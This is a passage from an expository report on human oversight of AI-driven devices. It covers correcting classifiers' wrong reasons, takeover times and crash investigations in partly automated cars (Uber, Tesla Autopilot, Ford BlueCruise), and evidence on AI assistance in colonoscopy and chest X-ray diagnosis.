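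Schramowski and colleagues tested both methods on pictures of clothing with a small patch in one corner. The patch's shade indicated the class in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without corrections, the network classified 97% of the training pictures and 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised test accuracy to 82%, and either adding three copies or using the penalty raised it to 85%. However, the corrections came from a simulated user who never made a mistake.

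### A network that looked at the wrong part of a leaf

They then applied the penalty to a real problem, detecting a fungal disease in sugar beet. They cut discs from healthy and infected leaves, placed them on a nutrient gel, and photographed them with a hyperspectral camera, which records many more wavelengths than an ordinary one. A neural network classified the pictures with 99% accuracy, which seemed suspiciously high. Heat maps suggested that, for infected leaves, the network was relying on the gel, which reflected light differently under them than under healthy leaves.

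A plant physiologist decided that the network should never base its answer on the background, and the researchers retrained it with a penalty for doing so. They had no pictures without the misleading clue, so they replaced the backgrounds artificially and tested the original and retrained networks again. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies for healthy and diseased leaves, so guessing would give 50%.

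| Test pictures | Original network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with the average background colour | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average colour of the whole picture | 50% | 82% |

The corrected network did worse on the original pictures but better on the altered ones, and its heat maps now highlighted the disease spots. A manufacturer who tested only on the original pictures would miss this improvement. But the corrected network also lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed, so either it still used the background a little or the artificial pictures caused errors. Leaves photographed in a field would be a better test.

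The correction only partly worked on ordinary colour photographs, where the network still relied on the background in some cases and its accuracy fell from 89% to 87%. Schramowski and colleagues suggest that the hyperspectral network was easier to correct because it could use wavelengths outside the visible range. When a user tells a model to ignore a misleading clue, the model needs a useful one to replace it. Most household devices have ordinary cameras, so fixing some of their mistakes may require a better sensor rather than more corrections.

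This study also provides only limited evidence about users, because the expert gave one general rule after studying the explanations and the researchers simulated the rest of the interaction. A robot's owner would have to notice a bad reason from a few pictures, without knowing how the developers had trained the network. The method also assumes that heat maps accurately show what the network used, which they often don't. A wrong map could lead the owner to correct a reason the network never used.

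### Mistakes in the corrections

In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), 20 people taught a system joint physical activities by demonstrating them and describing what they were doing. The system showed what it had learned through narrated demonstrations of its own, and the participants corrected it in the same way. Most had time for only one round. The completeness of the resulting programs rose by a statistically significant 16.7% on average. Their correctness rose by 6.9%, which could be due to chance, and the changes varied so widely that some programs probably became less correct. Eighteen of the 20 participants said the system was easy to correct, so ease of use is a poor guide to whether corrections work.

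Asking users about cases where the AI is uncertain makes wrong corrections more likely. The beginners in the wildlife-camera experiment would have mislabelled about 40% of the photographs the AI deferred, and a camera that learned from their answers would train on those errors. If the errors were random, a large number of labels could still improve the model. But one household supplies few labels, and its errors may follow a pattern, such as always mistaking shoelaces for cables.

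Software can look for corrections that contradict one another. *Talking Back* (2025) describes a system called Frank, which questions the user when a new label conflicts with the label of a similar earlier example. The user can then withdraw the new label or change either label. *Talking Back* also proposes letting the user explain how the two examples differ, for instance by saying that one object is a cable because it has a plug. Checking for contradictions would help with careless mistakes, but it would miss consistent ones, such as calling every shoelace a cable.

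Even when a user's label is correct, the model may not generalise from it. If the owner corrects the robot about a black cable on a pale carpet, the robot may learn to recognise black lines and still miss a white cable. An update can also make the model worse at something it already did well. Testing only the corrected cases would reveal neither problem, so developers also need to test the model on separate examples of familiar and unfamiliar objects.

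### Does giving feedback reduce trust?

Correcting a device can also change what users think of it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, asked 153 people to review 90 photographs in which a program had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. Some participants corrected the boxes and believed the program would learn from their corrections. The others only judged whether each result was right. The researchers had actually drawn the boxes in advance so that accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%.

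People who corrected the boxes trusted the program less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it had improved. The researchers suspect that fixing an error makes it easier to remember. The effect on trust was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in ratings.

The finding also weakened in follow-up work. In their 2026 experiments, Honeycutt and colleagues combined data from two of the original groups with data from two new ones to separate the effect of drawing boxes from the effect of believing that the program was learning. This belief made no significant difference. Compared with people who only judged the results, those who corrected boxes thought the program had got worse over time, but their trust and their estimates of its accuracy did not differ significantly. The paper's abstract nevertheless claims that feedback lowered both.

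In two further experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, some participants corrected the list of words that a program gave as its reasons for classifying a text. This had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues think that people resent correcting obvious mistakes but feel that choosing relevant words shapes the program to their own way of thinking. They also cite a 2018 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly. However, the text program also explained its answers and the face program did not, so the explanations could have caused the difference in results.

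A user who loses trust may stop giving corrections. Kulesza and colleagues cite Yang and Newman's research on learning thermostats, which found that users were less inclined to keep giving feedback when the thermostat seemed to ignore it. EluciDebug showed users the effect of each correction, with arrows beside numbers that had risen or fallen and a grey background behind messages whose predicted sport had changed. Teso and Kersting point out that the model is probably wrong in difficult cases. If a device asks only about those, its owner could come to underestimate it, even if it handles everything else well.

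### Learning on a small chip

Neither EluciDebug nor the plant-disease networks ran on a microcontroller, so these experiments do not show how much time or energy an update would take on one, but the memory it would need can be estimated. Standard training calculates a change for every parameter. For a network with a million parameters, storing these changes at 32 bits each takes four megabytes, about sixteen times the working memory of a chip with 256 kilobytes. Training also has to store intermediate results, which takes more memory.

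Low precision also makes it hard to learn from small corrections. If an 8-bit parameter can range from −1 to 1, its possible values are about 0.008 apart. If a correction calls for a change of 0.001, rounding would usually leave the parameter unchanged.

A device can save memory by updating only the network's last layer. A layer that connects 100 features to ten classes has 1,010 parameters, which fit with their changes into about 8 kilobytes at 32 bits. The device can then reweight the features it already detects but cannot learn to detect new ones. Penalizing wrong reasons takes extra computation because training must also calculate how each parameter affects the explanation. Using altered copies instead avoids this computation but makes training longer.

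Some corrections require no learning. A robot vacuum can store one spot on its map as safe to clean without changing its image-recognition network. This takes little computation and is easy to undo, but it does not help the robot recognise the same object in another room. For broader improvements, the device could send corrections to a phone or server, which would train the model and return an update. The owner would then have to share the pictures, and the device would need a connection.

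Training on a server also lets a manufacturer combine corrections from many homes. If five owners label the same kind of object, each with 80% accuracy and independent errors, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. A device that learns from one owner has no other owners' labels to correct that owner's mistakes. But combining corrections can't determine what each owner prefers, such as whether the robot should clean around the dog's bed, and it doesn't remove mistakes that most owners make.

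### Certifying a device that keeps changing

A safety test applies to the model the testers examined. If a manufacturer sells 10,000 identical devices and each learns from its owner, there will soon be up to 10,000 different models that the testers have not examined.

One safeguard is to run each updated model on a fixed set of test cases and restore the previous version if the results are worse. Kulesza and colleagues recommend letting users undo their corrections. But the test set may not fit on a small chip. A hundred uncompressed greyscale pictures of 96 by 96 pixels take up about 0.9 megabytes, more than many microcontrollers can store. A hundred cases would also be too few to detect rare but dangerous errors.

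In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) mention a 2016 proposal by Tate and colleagues to license AI that learns. The licence would specify the capabilities for which people may use the system in future. Mueller and colleagues suggest that some capabilities might qualify for a licence only if the system can explain itself well enough. A regulator would still have to test whether the explanations help people find errors.

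It seems easier to restrict what the device can learn. A robot vacuum could learn which objects to avoid while a fixed program stops it at the top of the stairs. As with Schöning and colleagues' bounded controller, testers can check the limits without predicting every correction. This approach works only if the manufacturer can separate the safety function from the part that learns. That is harder for a medical device that learns to make diagnoses, because a wrong correction could change the output that the safety tests were meant to check.

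## Driver assistance: simulators, road data and crash investigations

Driving is the hardest case for a device that asks its user for help. A robot vacuum can stop and wait for an answer, but a car at 70 mph covers about 31 metres every second, and its driver may have had nothing to do for the past hour. After some crashes, official investigators have worked out, sometimes to a fraction of a second, what the car displayed and where the driver was looking.

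### Partial and conditional automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into levels. With partial automation (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and notice hazards and failures of the automation. Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems, although BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. With conditional automation (Level 3), the car also monitors the road, under limited conditions such as a motorway traffic jam. The driver may do something else but has to take over when the car signals.

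This takeover request is the closest equivalent to deferral in driving. The driver has to notice it, look up, put down whatever they are holding, work out what is happening, decide what to do, brake or steer, and then steady the car. Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the first deliberate braking or steering, so it leaves out the time spent steadying the car.

A Level 2 car may meet a hazard without issuing a takeover request, because its designers assume the driver is already watching. The driver then has to detect the car's error as well as correct it, which Gaube and colleagues rank as the more demanding form of oversight.

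### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, most of them in driving simulators. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 85 metres in that time, and it needs roughly another 70 metres to stop if the driver brakes hard on a dry road. The average driver would therefore need about five seconds' warning to stop before a stationary obstacle. With the same warning, a driver who took six seconds to take over would hit the obstacle at full speed.

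Drivers took over faster when they were not holding a device or looking away from the road for another task. They also responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual message alone, so a silent request on the dashboard delays their response when there may be little time to spare. Age had no consistent effect on how quickly they took over.

Drivers also got faster with practice during the experiment, so the average may underestimate the takeover time of a driver who gets one request a month. Averages also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and a carmaker has to plan for them. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions come from the slow outliers.

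Drivers may take much longer to resume control when nothing forces them to hurry. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 drivers travelling at 70 mph took between about 2 and 26 seconds to respond to non-urgent requests to take over. A car can allow for this by issuing the request early when it is approaching its motorway exit, but not when it has just detected an obstacle.

### Faster takeovers and better takeovers

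Zhang and colleagues also found that people took over faster in more urgent situations. A short takeover time may therefore mean only that the driver was in danger. In a 2013 simulator study, Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave distracted drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers with five seconds' warning reacted sooner but generally handled the situation worse, so reaction time alone would have been a misleading measure of which warning was better.

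Martens and Zhang acknowledge that the meta-analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well. For a good takeover, the driver must also check the next lane before swerving and avoid braking harder than necessary. This requires knowledge of the surrounding traffic, which an alarm does not provide.

Looking away from the road impairs driving even after the driver looks back. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), an investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a simulator study of ordinary driving by Horrey and Wickens. A hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds ahead only after the driver had looked back at the road. Drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds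 took 2 seconds and crashed more often.

### Displaying uncertainty and reasons

Displaying a car's confidence estimate could prepare the driver to take over. In 2013, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues tested this with 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated snowstorm. Drivers who saw a continuous display of how well the car could drive itself took over faster when necessary than those who didn't, although they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less.

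Beller, Heesen and Vollrath published a similar experiment the same year, in which a symbol appeared when the automation was uncertain. Drivers who saw it kept a larger safety margin when the automation failed. They also trusted the car more than drivers without the symbol did, whereas trust fell in the other experiment, although driving improved in both.

These displays also have drawbacks. In a 2019 simulator study, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues showed uncertainty as an animated heartbeat with a number. Takeovers became safer and drivers adjusted how often they looked at the road, but their workload rose and they did worse at their other task. That may be acceptable in a Level 2 car, whose driver should not have another task, but it makes a Level 3 car somewhat less useful, because its driver is meant to be free to do other things.

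The evidence on displaying reasons is more mixed. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015) had 64 people drive a simulated car that sometimes braked by itself. People drove poorly when messages described only the car's action, such as "car is braking". They drove better with messages that gave the reason, such as "obstacle ahead", which they could check by looking at the road, and they preferred these messages. Those given both the action and the reason drove most safely but also had more negative feelings.

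In all of these experiments, the researchers controlled when the car was uncertain and made sure that the display showed this accurately. The results show that drivers can use an accurate uncertainty signal, but not that real cars can produce one.

### Paying attention when nothing happens

Supervising a car is difficult partly because hazards are rare. The NTSB cites laboratory work by Kosovicheva and colleagues in which participants briefly viewed driving scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, participants missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards.

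Carmakers therefore monitor the driver, either by measuring force on the steering wheel or by tracking the eyes with a camera. In a 2024 study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, 14 people new to Autopilot drove a Tesla for a month and covered 12,161 miles with the system on. They received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. After the first week, the number of warnings that escalated because the driver did not respond fell by 64%.

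The drivers ignored fewer warnings, but this is weak evidence that they were supervising more attentively. As they learned how the warnings worked, they also looked away more and did other things more often, so they seem to have learned to do enough to stop the warnings and then return to what they were doing.

### Do partly automated cars crash less?

According to IIHS (2024), there is little evidence in crash records and insurance data that partial automation prevents collisions. The institute's president compared the technology to "power windows or heated seats".

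The main study, *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), examined the rates of rear-end and lane-departure crashes, which partial automation should prevent, in Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. Automotive Dive reports that BMWs with partial automation did not have lower crash rates than BMWs with only lane-departure prevention. Nissans with partial automation did have lower rates on motorways, but they had a similar advantage on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to switch the system on. Something else about these cars or their buyers probably explains the difference.

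This study also shows why crash rates are hard to interpret. Police reports did not record whether the automation was on when the car crashed, so Cicchino could only compare cars with and without the system. If owners rarely used it, even a large benefit would be hard to detect. The results also concern older systems. Newer ones may be better, or drivers may pay less attention when using them.

Comparing crash rates with and without automation can also mislead, because drivers may use automation more on safer roads. Suppose a car has one crash per million miles on motorways and three on city streets, whether or not the automation is on. If drivers do 90% of their automated miles on motorways but only 30% of their manual miles, the automated rate is 1.2 crashes per million miles and the manual rate is 2.4. The automation seems to halve the risk although it has no effect. A fair comparison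 also has to allow for differences in weather, drivers and the age of the cars.

Reporting can distort the figures just as much. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), an analysis of Autopilot crashes by the American road safety regulator, Tesla's wireless data largely cover crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. Only 18% of police-reported crashes set off an airbag. Comparing a count of airbag crashes with a count of all police-reported crashes would therefore make a car no safer than average seem more than five times as safe.

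The evidence is better for systems that intervene briefly in an emergency. IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance* reports that forward collision warning alone reduces rear-end crashes by 27%, while warning combined with automatic braking halves them. These figures come from different groups of cars, so the difference between them only roughly indicates what braking adds. Still, they suggest that alerts help many drivers and that a car can prevent many more crashes if it brakes without waiting for the driver. This supports a fall-back like the ones Schöning and colleagues described, in which a machine takes over from the AI.

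### The Uber test car

Uber's test car was meant to drive itself while a paid operator supervised. In its 2019 report on the car's fatal crash in Arizona, the NTSB reconstructed what the software did as a woman pushed a bicycle across the road.

Uber's test car first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the car discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path. It detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid reacting to false alarms. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act on it.

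The operator could have seen the woman but was looking at her phone, on which she had been streaming a television programme. The interface gave her no sign that anything was wrong. Yet the software's classifications kept changing for more than four seconds, which showed that they were uncertain and was longer than the average takeover in a simulator. A tone and the message "unidentified object ahead" might have given the operator time to brake.

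This would have worked only if the classifications rarely changed on ordinary journeys. If the tone had sounded every few minutes, the operator would probably have learned to ignore it. Uber added the one-second delay because it had a problem with false alarms, so a useful signal would have required better software as well as a better display.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, inadequate oversight of its operators, and failure to guard against complacency. These findings are less one-sided than the earlier claim that two interface decisions directly caused the death. In 2023, the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

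### Tesla's Autopilot

NHTSA examined 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside 377 because the evidence was unclear, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was not fully on or not relevant. In 211 of the others, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes killed a total of 14 people.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

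| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had met Autopilot's requirements for showing attention. The car's warnings were about the driver's engagement, and NHTSA does not report in its analysis whether the software was uncertain about the road ahead. According to NHTSA, these crashes were often severe because neither the system nor the driver reacted appropriately.

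Other crashes involved confusion about what the car was doing. If the driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autopilot stopped steering but kept controlling the speed. NHTSA counted 111 crashes in which drivers seem to have switched off the steering without meaning to. Of the 55 it studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the steering switched off. These drivers needed to know whether the car was still steering, which is much simpler information than a confidence estimate.

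In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its American cars with Autopilot, about two million, and changed the software. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the remedy's five parts:

- an optional setting that makes a steering override switch off the speed control too
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs away from highways
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
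- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- larger warnings, higher on the screen, in two models

All five concern the driver's attention or knowledge of the current mode, and none adds a signal for when Autopilot's reading of the road is uncertain. The first was off by default in cars already on the road, so it could help drivers who did not know they were confused only if they found the setting in a menu.

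NHTSA opened a follow-up inquiry in April 2024 after finding 20 crashes in cars with the new software. The crashes included all three types it had identified before: frontal collisions, loss of grip and accidental override. Its test centre found no difference in when the warnings began, whether the cabin camera was covered or not. The crash count alone does not show whether the new software reduced the risk, because that depends on how far the updated cars had driven. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the software.

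Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but this count doesn't show whether the remedy works. NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving system. In March 2026, it upgraded that inquiry to a stage that typically precedes a recall and expanded it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature after software fixes*. The concerns include poor visibility and whether the system warns drivers adequately.

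### Ford's BlueCruise

Two fatal crashes in early 2024 happened while drivers were using Ford's BlueCruise hands-free, even though it tracks the driver's eyes, which should be harder to fool than a sensor in the steering wheel. In each crash, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary car at night without braking or swerving. The table summarises the NTSB's reconstruction.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
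|---|---|---|
| Speed and limit | 75 mph in a 70 mph zone | 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone |
| Time the stopped car was in view | About 12 seconds | Up to about 5 seconds, less if traffic blocked the view |
| Driver's likely focus | Navigation screen | Phone held above the steering wheel |
| Last known attention alert | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Monitor's verdict in the last 5 seconds | Attentive, medium to high confidence | Attentive, high confidence |

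The monitor's mistakes have simple explanations. It gave an alert only after the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. A driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance back for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely, seeing the road 4% of the time without triggering an alert. In San Antonio, the driver looked at the road for between 0.4 seconds and one second of the last five, depending on which of NTSB's two figures is right. In Philadelphia, the phone was in the driver's line of sight, and the monitor could not distinguish looking at the phone from looking at the road.

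The drivers could also have been better informed about the car. Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control does not slow down for vehicles it has not detected moving. Ford designed it this way because the sensors may mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. Ford warned in the owner's manual that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but did not mention this specific limit. Drivers were responsible for watching the road, but a message that the car "may not brake for stopped vehicles at this speed" would have explained why watching the road mattered, without requiring the AI to detect its own errors.

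Emergency braking is a separate system that acts only if the camera and radar together reach the highest of six confidence levels, numbered 0 to 5. Ford told NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind to reach that level for a stationary vehicle in conditions like these. The Philadelphia recording covers the last two seconds before impact. The system briefly tracked another car that had swerved out of the way, then reported no vehicle for about a second. It detected the stopped car only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0. It requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but NTSB could not tell whether the driver received it.

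The difference from the Uber crash matters for any device that requests help. Uber's software showed signs of uncertainty for several seconds but did not report them to the driver. In Philadelphia, for most of the two seconds recorded, BlueCruise's reading for a road with a stopped car on it was the same as for an empty road, so even a perfect uncertainty display could not have warned the driver during that time. The San Antonio car did not record this information, so nobody can tell whether its sensor readings were uncertain.

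The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to distracted drivers who relied too much on the automation. Alcohol also contributed in Philadelphia, where the driver's estimated blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit. In March 2026, the board asked Ford to detect repeated short distractions, to distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and to require automatic emergency braking to be on during BlueCruise. Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations and stressed that the investigation had found no equipment failures, according to KTVZ. The monitor worked as Ford had designed it, so the absence of equipment failures doesn't address the main problem. WardsAuto reports that NHTSA's defects office has also opened an investigation.

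### What crash reports can establish

A single well-documented crash can prove that something is possible. The San Antonio data, for example, show that a driver can look mostly at a screen while the monitor classifies him as attentive. Investigators can also compare what the driver saw with what the software recorded, which they can't do from crash rates. Their conclusions about what would have prevented the crash are less well supported, because they cannot rerun it with a different interface.

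Crash reports are much less useful for estimating how often such failures happen. Ford reported 35 crashes involving its partial automation between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal. Calculating a crash rate would require knowing the distance driven with the system on, and Ford would have to know about every crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post in an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB contacted the company. It may be less likely to learn of crashes that kill the driver, because at least 16 of the 35 reports came from drivers or their representatives.

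Late reports add to the uncertainty. According to Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026), NHTSA began an inquiry in August 2025 because Tesla had submitted some crash reports "several months or more" after the crashes. A manufacturer with thorough wireless reporting may also look more dangerous than one that waits for customers to complain. NHTSA therefore considered both crash counts and whether individual crashes were avoidable when it compared Tesla with its competitors.

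The NTSB wants NHTSA to require cars with partial automation to record alerts and system faults, and to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. This would make the count of failures more complete. But when a driver notices a stopped car and steers around it, there is no crash to report, so regulators would also need records of successful takeovers to know how often drivers correct the automation in time.

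## Medical devices: trials and clinical use

Researchers can test medical interfaces more directly than car displays because doctors can often find out later, from a laboratory or a follow-up examination, whether they were right. Colonoscopy equipment is particularly informative because its AI can do two different jobs. During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, growths that sometimes turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box on the live picture around anything that resembles a polyp, and the doctor can inspect the spot immediately. Classification software predicts whether a polyp is harmless or is an adenoma, a common kind that can become cancerous. The doctor can't confirm this prediction by looking and has to wait for a laboratory to examine the removed polyp.

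Fok and Weld argue that AI advice helps mainly when people can verify it. If so, detection software should help doctors more than classification software does.

### Boxes around possible polyps

The usual measure of detection is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with a high detection rate are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Soleymanjahi et al., 2024) combines 44 randomised trials and reports that the software raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. In some of these trials, patients had two colonoscopies in a row so that researchers could count the adenomas the first one missed. There, the software cut the share of missed adenomas from 35.3% to 16.1%.

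Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, reviewed the evidence for NICE, which advises the English health service on treatments. They analysed each product separately. Every detection system raised the detection rate, although for two the increase could have been due to chance. Withdrawing the camera, when doctors do most of their searching, took less than a minute longer on average with the systems.

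The evidence that the software reduces cancer is weaker. Downes and colleagues found no significant increase in the detection of advanced adenomas, which carry the highest risk, and none of the trials measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer. The doctors also knew when the software was on, and may have searched differently because researchers were watching.

Doctors who already find many adenomas seem to gain little from detection software. *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* describes a trial of 1,373 people in which doctors found adenomas in 54.7% of patients when they used the software and 53.9% when they did not. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, Maas, Rath and colleagues (2024) report that experienced doctors at seven hospitals found adenomas in 38.4% of patients with the software and 37.7% without it. In both trials, however, the software helped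 doctors find more sessile serrated lesions, which are flat and easy to overlook.

The largest study of routine use is more favourable. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 randomly selected American veterans' facilities that had the software with 97 that did not. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that the study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies and that detection rose significantly whatever the doctor's skill. Because the study tested the effect of having the software available, its result should include doctors who ignored it.

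For *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists, the specialists who perform colonoscopies. Those early in their careers often responded to every alert from the AI software, while most of those late in their careers stopped using it because they found it distracting. Barkun and colleagues cite studies that counted 26 or 27 false alarms per colonoscopy, most of them brief. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common each attitude is, but they suggest one reason why results vary more in daily practice than in trials.

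Better detection also leads doctors to remove more harmless polyps. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports a relative increase of 11% to 39%. Each removal carries a small risk and creates work for the laboratory. In the trial of 1,373 people, the rates were 14.7% with the software and 13.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Software that classifies the polyp

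Reliable classification would let doctors leave harmless polyps in place, or discard small ones without sending them to a laboratory. Downes and colleagues found only nine studies in which doctors used classification software during live examinations. The studies covered three products in total, and each included between 61 and 630 polyps. In some, doctors recognised dangerous polyps more often with the software, while others found the opposite or no clear difference. The studies differed too much to combine. Some also excluded low-confidence diagnoses, where doctors most need help.

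A larger study, *Computer-assisted versus unassisted optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps*, followed 30 endoscopists who classified 1,827 polyps of up to 5 millimetres. They recognised 85.6% of the adenomas with the software, not significantly different from their result without it. Use of the software depended on the room and the doctor's choice, so the comparison was not randomised. If doctors used it for difficult polyps, the comparison would understate its benefit.

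Beginners may also benefit even if the average doesn't show it. *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* cites evidence that classification software can bring non-experts up to the level of experts. In the paper's own test of the software alone, the AI often returned "no prediction". Deferring in this way is sensible if the AI would otherwise have guessed, but the doctor must then classify the polyp without help.

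In *Implementation strategies to optimize diagnostic accuracy of computer-assisted optical polyp diagnosis*, Oleksiw, Djinbachian and von Renteln (2025) propose skipping laboratory analysis of a polyp only when the doctor and the AI agree. How well this works depends on how often both make the same mistake. If the doctor sees the AI's answer before deciding, agreement may mean only that the doctor followed it.

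### Does ease of checking explain the difference?

The results fit the prediction, since detection software usually helps and nobody has shown that classification software reliably does. But detection and classification also differ in other ways.

Suppose a doctor working alone finds 80 of 100 adenomas, and the software marks 90 of the 100, with independent errors. The software will mark 18 of the 20 that the doctor would have missed. If the doctor recognises those 18 on a second look, the two together find 98. Now suppose that a doctor and a classifier each classify 85 of 100 polyps correctly, again with independent errors. They disagree on roughly 26, and each is right on about half of those. A doctor who cannot tell which of them is right when they disagree will still classify 85 correctly.

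Detection only requires either the doctor or the software to notice the polyp, while classification requires the doctor to choose between two answers. This could explain the whole difference in results between the two tasks, even if both kinds of advice were equally hard to check.

However, doctors can follow up every box only because they can usually dismiss a false alarm in a moment. If they had to remove tissue at each of 26 false alarms, they wouldn't use the software. The extra removals of harmless polyps also support the role of checking, because the errors that get through are the ones a second look can't catch. By looking again, a doctor can confirm that the box contains a polyp but not that the polyp is an adenoma.

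The benefit of an assistant also depends on how much room doctors have to improve. In the trials with repeat examinations, doctors working alone missed about a third of adenomas, so even a mediocre assistant could have pointed out some they had overlooked. There is also more evidence on detection than on classification. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (2026) combines 48 randomised trials of detection, covering 38,986 patients. The studies of classification are much smaller, so a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

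Ease of checking therefore seems to be part of the explanation, probably because it lets users dismiss false alarms with little effort. Unlike the maze experiments, none of these trials varied ease of checking while keeping everything else the same.

### Explanations for a biased or mistaken model

An explanation could make a classification easier to check by showing what the AI relied on. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023, two years before their experiment on withheld predictions. The Hospitalist reports that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states each diagnosed nine patients with acute respiratory failure. The AI estimated the likelihood of each of the three common causes, and 226 participants also saw a heat map of the chest X-ray.

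The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the researchers used a deliberately biased model for some patients, and that its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This should have been a favourable test of the explanations, because the heat maps showed the model's bad reasons.

Heat maps did not protect clinicians from being misled by a biased model. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with the normal model's predictions and heat maps than when working alone. With the biased model's predictions, they were 11.3 points less accurate than when working alone, or 9.1 points less accurate if they also saw heat maps. The difference between those two losses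 could be due to chance.

In Fok and Weld's example, a doctor sees a highlighted mark outside the lung, which is an obvious reason to reject the diagnosis. Jabbour's participants had a harder task, because they had to recognise what the coloured region showed, know that it was irrelevant to the diagnosis, and conclude that the AI was wrong about the patient. Radiologists might have done better, but most hospital doctors are not radiologists, and a manufacturer can't count on every user of a device having a specialist's training.

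*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood et al., 2024) compared two ways of explaining an AI's advice on chest X-rays. Local explanations marked the part of the X-ray behind the advice, and global explanations showed similar X-rays from earlier patients. In the study, 220 radiologists and other physicians each judged eight cases with a simulated AI that was about as accurate as an expert (AuntMinnie, *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*).

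| | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians' accuracy when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

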